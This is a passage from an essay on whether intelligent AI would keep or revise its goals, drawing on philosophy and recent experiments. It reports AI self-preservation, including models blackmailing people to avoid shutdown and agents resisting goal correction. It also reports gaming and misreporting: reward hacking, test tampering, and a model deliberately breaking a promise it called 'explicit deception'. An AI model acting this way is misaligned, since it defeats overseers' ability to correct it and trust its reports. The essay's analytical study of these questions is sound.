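The hedonistic agent gives up paperclips, as the objection predicts, but it replaces them with an easy goal, not a wise one. It would abandon a cure for cancer just as readily. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever, and then it only needs to stop anyone from reversing the change. They think that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its scores and could be hard to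 stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switched it off.

A realistic agent would leave its utility function alone, but it still might not play chess. If its goal refers to a reward signal, it might tamper with the program that reports the results. Omohundro similarly points out that a robot whose goal is to increase the number in a register that counts its wins could do so without playing. He thinks a goal about what happens in the world would avoid this problem.

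These theorems clarify that Omohundro's argument requires an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. They don't show that a superintelligence would be a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since such agents are defined to pursue it. They also think that an agent built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), would have an incentive to change its goal.

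Theorem 16 also requires an agent that always chooses the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the guarantee fails for agents that sometimes choose a slightly worse one, and that their performance can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. Discounting helps explain why. In the example above, a change that ended all paperclip production 39 steps later would reduce present value by only 6 × 0.9³⁹, or about 0.1. An agent that tolerated errors of that size might accept the change. So an imperfect agent could lose its goal by mistake, although nothing in this process would steer it towards a better one.

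An agent that protects its goal also protects any mistake in it. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist correction. An AI might know that its goal of making paperclips came from a programmer's error and still have good reason to keep the programmer from changing its code.

### When changing the goal pays

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

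- **Social signalling.** Others may refuse to make a deal with an agent they can't trust. It could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify the change.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what its goals are, and it may have reason to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may already have the final goal of becoming an agent that is motivated by, for example, compassion.
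- **Storage costs.** Part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory and almost never affect a decision, so deleting that part could be worthwhile.

Omohundro's own exceptions overlap with these. In one, an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows it to potential attackers. Taking revenge might use up resources, but a visible desire for it could deter them.

Miller and colleagues illustrate signalling with a story about a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence. Its programmers are afraid of it and ask what it can do to reassure them. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they would probably know this. It considers pretending to change its goal, but thinks they would probably catch it. So it really changes its utility function, giving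 equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

The AI has a reason to change its goal only if others can at least partly observe that goal and the AI cares how they will treat it. Otherwise, if behaving differently would produce more paperclips, it could presumably behave differently without changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who has a brain scanner and threatens to shoot you unless you change your utility function. Behaving as if you had changed it wouldn't help, because the scanner would show that you hadn't.

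Later in the story, the AI becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to. It searches its own code for anything its former self might have hidden there to restore the old goal. Goal-content integrity now benefits humanity. But the AI's first choice would have been to fool the programmers and keep its original goal, and an AI already far more powerful than everyone else would not need to bargain. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments for AI risk.

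In most of these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its existing goals. The AI in the story comes to care about people because they could switch it off, not because it realises that paperclips are pointless. An agent that wanted to become compassionate would be closer to what the objector has in mind, but something would first have to give it that desire.

### Working out what the goal means

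The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks an AI might have to reason about its final goal because its makers could not specify the goal completely. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), he asks whether staples would count as paperclips, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or ordinary paperclips if there were no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If paperclips had to have some chance of being useful, the paperclip maximiser would be much less threatening. Programmers could settle some of these cases in advance, but Petersen thinks the AI would have to work out the rest.

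Petersen acknowledges that any standard an AI uses to revise its final goal can look like its real final goal. He answers that the AI could aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and desires until they fit together, with none of them exempt from revision. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

Petersen then argues that coherence could lead to ethics. An agent's plans have to fit with what its future selves will want, and for software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He extends this need for coherence backwards to the humans who designed the AI, and from them to everyone else. The AI would try to find a goal that made sense of all these people's goals together, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically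 be ethical at about 30%. His argument does not cover a goal simple enough to specify in full, such as maximising the number of objects of an exact shape, size and alloy.

The least convincing step in Petersen's argument is the one from descendants to designers. An AI has reason to care what its successors want because they will carry on its work, but that doesn't give it a reason to adopt its designers' wishes. Many people know that natural selection favoured reproduction and still use contraception. The AI might also settle unclear cases in whatever way came naturally to it. Everitt and colleagues add that if learning changes a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will want to stop learning. Petersen's argument works better for an AI whose fixed goal is to find out what people meant, but the designers of such an AI would already have solved much of the problem.

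### But humans change their goals

People do seem to change their final goals, sometimes knowingly. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. They may not like children much, but they expect to love this one for its own sake once it is born. They are choosing to take on a new final goal, and few people would call that irrational.

Bostrom suggests several explanations. The future parent may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which includes coming to love the child. People also have inconsistent goals and may change some of them to reduce the conflict. On the first two explanations, the change serves something the person already wanted, so it is not a counterexample to goal-content integrity.

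This explanation is harder to apply to every case. Petersen mentions Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value "warm cheer over cold cash" and seems better for it. You could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and just found a better way to get it, but Petersen replies that happiness is too vague a goal to draw a sharp line between finding a means to it and deciding what it is.

Dung offers two replies to the comparison with humans. The first is that human final goals might be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This isn't very persuasive, because people sometimes starve themselves for a political cause, and the reply would imply that most of what they care about is only a means to staying alive. The second is that many current AI systems get their final goals from processes that are independent of their reasoning, which may not be true of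 people. This is a better reason not to assume that an AI would change its goals as people do, though Dung is unsure how far it applies beyond reinforcement learning.

The human examples show that a mind can be generally intelligent without guarding its final goals very carefully. An AI that resembled people in this way might change its goals too, but that would depend on how it was built, not just on how intelligent it was.

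### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether even a perfectly rational agent must protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, or taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, or choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that abandoning a goal does not amount to failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

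Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the first day painting but never presses the button. She doesn't paint on the second day, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. On this view, she never fails at a goal that she still has.

This fits a common view of instrumental reason, the wide-scope approach, which Way (2010) defends in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*. On this view, rationality requires people either to intend the necessary means to their ends or to give up those ends. Someone who intends to get fit but refuses to exercise can become consistent by exercising or by no longer intending to get fit, and the requirement doesn't favour either option.

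The obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, nobody else will paint it, and she knows she won't finish unless she keeps the goal. So when she decides, pressing the button is a necessary means to something she wants.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to throw away means she will need, such as her only brush. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unfinished, finishing it is no longer her goal.

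If Marian wants a blue wall, this exception is hard to accept, because the wall will be unfinished whether she throws away the brush or gives up the desire. The exception makes more sense if all she wants is never to fail at a goal she currently has. What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent is like the Marian who wants a blue wall, and it would press the button. Southan and colleagues can reply that having a goal need not involve ranking whole futures by it, and that a superintelligence might have goals in some looser sense. That is possible, but the critics can fairly ask whether something that ignored such an obvious threat to its goal would really be pursuing that goal.

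The timing argument is only that means-rationality doesn't forbid an AI from giving up its goal, not that any AI will do so. Keeping a goal still usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and a particular AI might keep its goal for other reasons. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what agents would tend to choose if their desires were selected at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured. Some rational agents could drop their goals despite this bias. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, an AI might give up paperclips for some reason other than seeing that they were pointless, and its next goal could be making thumbtacks.

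## What do present AI systems show?

The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. How likely one is depends on what developers try to build and what their methods tend to produce. Hardly any software engineers want to destroy the world, and that could matter more than how many dangerous minds are possible, but their intentions could matter very little if training often produces goals that nobody asked for. Both sides cite today's AI systems as evidence because they are the only ones anyone can observe.

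Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody writes a final goal into such a model. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of human writing, and to do this well it has to learn a lot about what people mean, want and disapprove of. They then shape its behavior by training it to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly. For tasks such as programming, an automatic grader often scores the answers instead. So a language model learns what people mean before it acquires any settled way of acting, whereas the AI in Loosemore's dopamine story starts with a rigid goal.

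### Understanding what people meant

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports trying the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it said it would not, because the point was to save lives and end suffering.

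Thorstad also discusses a simple game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. GPT-4o answered that this would be a mistake, because the game gave points for chests, not keys. But that answer depends on keys being a means to points, so an agent that wanted keys for their own sake could agree with it and still go on collecting them.

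*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested this kind of understanding on a larger scale. A language model recalled decisions that AIs and robots make in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and suggested other things each machine could have done. Three people then judged 264 possible actions in 51 of these situations. On the 189 actions where all three agreed, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same verdict 79.4% of the time, and up to 95.8% when it had a constitution, a written list of rules, to apply. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time.

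In one situation, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser asks what it should do. When given a constitution, Gemini answered almost exactly as the objectors expect. It rejected carrying on regardless, and approved of stopping to ask the AI's creators for clarification and of questioning its core programming "even if it means deviating from my initial directive".

Sermanet and colleagues think their results challenge the orthogonality thesis. They propose that an AI that misunderstands instructions in such trivial ways is unlikely to be broadly powerful, which they call the "Paperclip Paradox". This is a good reply to stories in which a brilliant machine fails to grasp what its makers meant, and to that extent it supports Loosemore. But Bostrom's paperclip maximiser doesn't have to misunderstand anybody. Gemini was also judging written descriptions of what an AI might do, rather than having to act itself,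 and the cases on which everyone agreed were probably the easiest.

Another of their results is less encouraging for the objectors. When they told Gemini, without a constitution, to swap its ideas of good and bad, its agreement with the human judges dropped to 23.3%. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so Gemini must have used its moral knowledge to disagree that often. A constitution of 128 heavily amended rules kept agreement at 92.3% under the same instruction. In both cases, how Gemini used its moral knowledge depended heavily on the instructions it was given.

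### Does intelligence need human values?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks values are more deeply involved in intelligence than this suggests. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he calls an absolute separation between the two "highly unrealistic". His view resembles Railton's suggestion that learning about the world and learning what matters depend on each other, but Heylighen's argument is partly about computation.

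No agent can examine every possible course of action. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, different 500-word answers. An intelligent agent therefore needs some way to pick out the few options worth considering, and Heylighen thinks values provide it. Animals evolved their values, while language models absorb theirs from human writing, in which he expects decent suggestions to be far more common than monstrous ones.

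A language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible might investigate exotic materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh at zero. He accepts that a developer could try to force a model to serve one goal above all others, but thinks this would destroy the flexibility that makes it intelligent.

The calculation shows that an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but not that this sense must include human ethics. Chess programs also face too many possibilities to check them all, and they beat every human by learning which positions tend to lead to a win. Heylighen could reply that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields, and that human writing is the only known source of a sense of relevance as broad as a language model's. That may be right about present systems. But human writing also describes many murderers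 and hostile robots, so his estimate of zero seems too confident. He does acknowledge that a model might take unethical steps, such as blackmail, to help its user.

### Acting against what people meant

A model can understand what people want and still do something else. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests for reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Some models stated the rules of a game and explicitly dismissed legitimate ways to play before breaking the rules. A model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, which makes confusion an unlikely explanation.

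Cheating alone doesn't reveal what a model is trying to achieve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. Ordinary behaviour can't show this, because a model that wants a high score and one that wants to help will do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helping.

So researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of programming and that users, for example, preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it thought the grader liked, the grader's preferences had influenced the code more than the users' had.

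They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of its reinforcement learning, all without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the results changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of programming style. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it broke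 the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer, called its plan "explicit deception", and then carried it out. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

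This is strong evidence against the idea that a clever AI would do what its makers intended once it understood their intentions. Late in training, the model had learned what its makers wanted and usually acted against it. But the result comes from a single training run and short tasks, and safety training might have made a difference. Still, released models do cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

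The late model rarely broke its promise when it thought the grader wanted honesty, so it was not attached to dishonesty. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so they may not have measured a final goal.

They also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing programming tests until they learned to tamper with the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 percentage points in the tampering version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The tampering models presumably understood users about as well as the originals did, but training had changed how they used that understanding, even on a question of style unrelated to tampering.

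### Do models protect their values?

Omohundro predicted that advanced AIs would remove contradictions from their preferences and then defend those preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of both in language models. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

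They then tried to fit a utility function to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The function predicts that a model will prefer *x* to *y* with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. For example, if *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

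Such functions fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle of preferences like the one that kept Omohundro's traveller going round three cities. This supports Omohundro's expectation that capable systems will come to resemble agents with utility functions, although he imagined them getting there by inspecting and repairing themselves, which these models did not do. Mazeika and colleagues also found cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being, which counts against the view that better reasoning guarantees better morals.

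Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their future values, as goal-content integrity would predict, but Mazeika and colleagues found no evidence that they would actively resist such changes. The models were choosing between two sentences, and the choice had no consequences for them. They may also have learned from human writing that people dislike the idea of having their values changed.

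Some models have gone further than stating a preference, though only in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, a model whose instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests learned that a man was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from serving their goal. One acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, but decided that the stakes were too high. This is close to the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and a goal given in the instructions was enough to produce it.

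### Training better values

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for training that would prevent this behaviour. In three fictional scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples more often included ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

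In the most efficient training material, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million words or word fragments of this material worked as well as 85 million of the earlier kind, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models got their expectations of how an AI behaves partly from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. In separate tests, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

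This could give some encouragement to objectors who think that understanding why something is wrong changes what an intelligent being does, since reasons worked much better than bare examples and their effect carried over to new situations. But Claude's developers chose what it should learn and trained it accordingly. Claude did not consider the reasons and decide to reform. The models that learned to tamper with tests also show that training can spread worse dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed grader, or that their tests cover every situation in which Claude might do harm.

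### Goals that come from outside

Heylighen finds it reassuring that language models get their goals from users. He argues that, unlike living things, they have no drive to maintain themselves and so no reason of their own to want power or survival. This isn't entirely reassuring, because in the blackmail tests a goal from outside was enough to give models a reason to avoid a shutdown. Heylighen expects safeguards to prevent wrongs as obvious as blackmail, and Anthropic's results partly support this.

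None of these experiments let a model examine and replace its final goal, which the agents described by Everitt and colleagues can do. Deutsch could say that systems that don't choose their own motivations reveal little about a mind that does. People who worry about superintelligence can also question the encouraging results, because a model may behave well while developers can grade and retrain it, but differently once they can't. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model has learned to seek approval, there may be nothing to keep it acting as its developers intended when there is no grader.

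Future systems might also get goals through selection. Heylighen advises against giving AI agents the power to copy themselves. He thinks that if the copies varied and the ones that spread best survived, they could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity. The agents would then have goals that no user gave them, without having worked out what was worth wanting.
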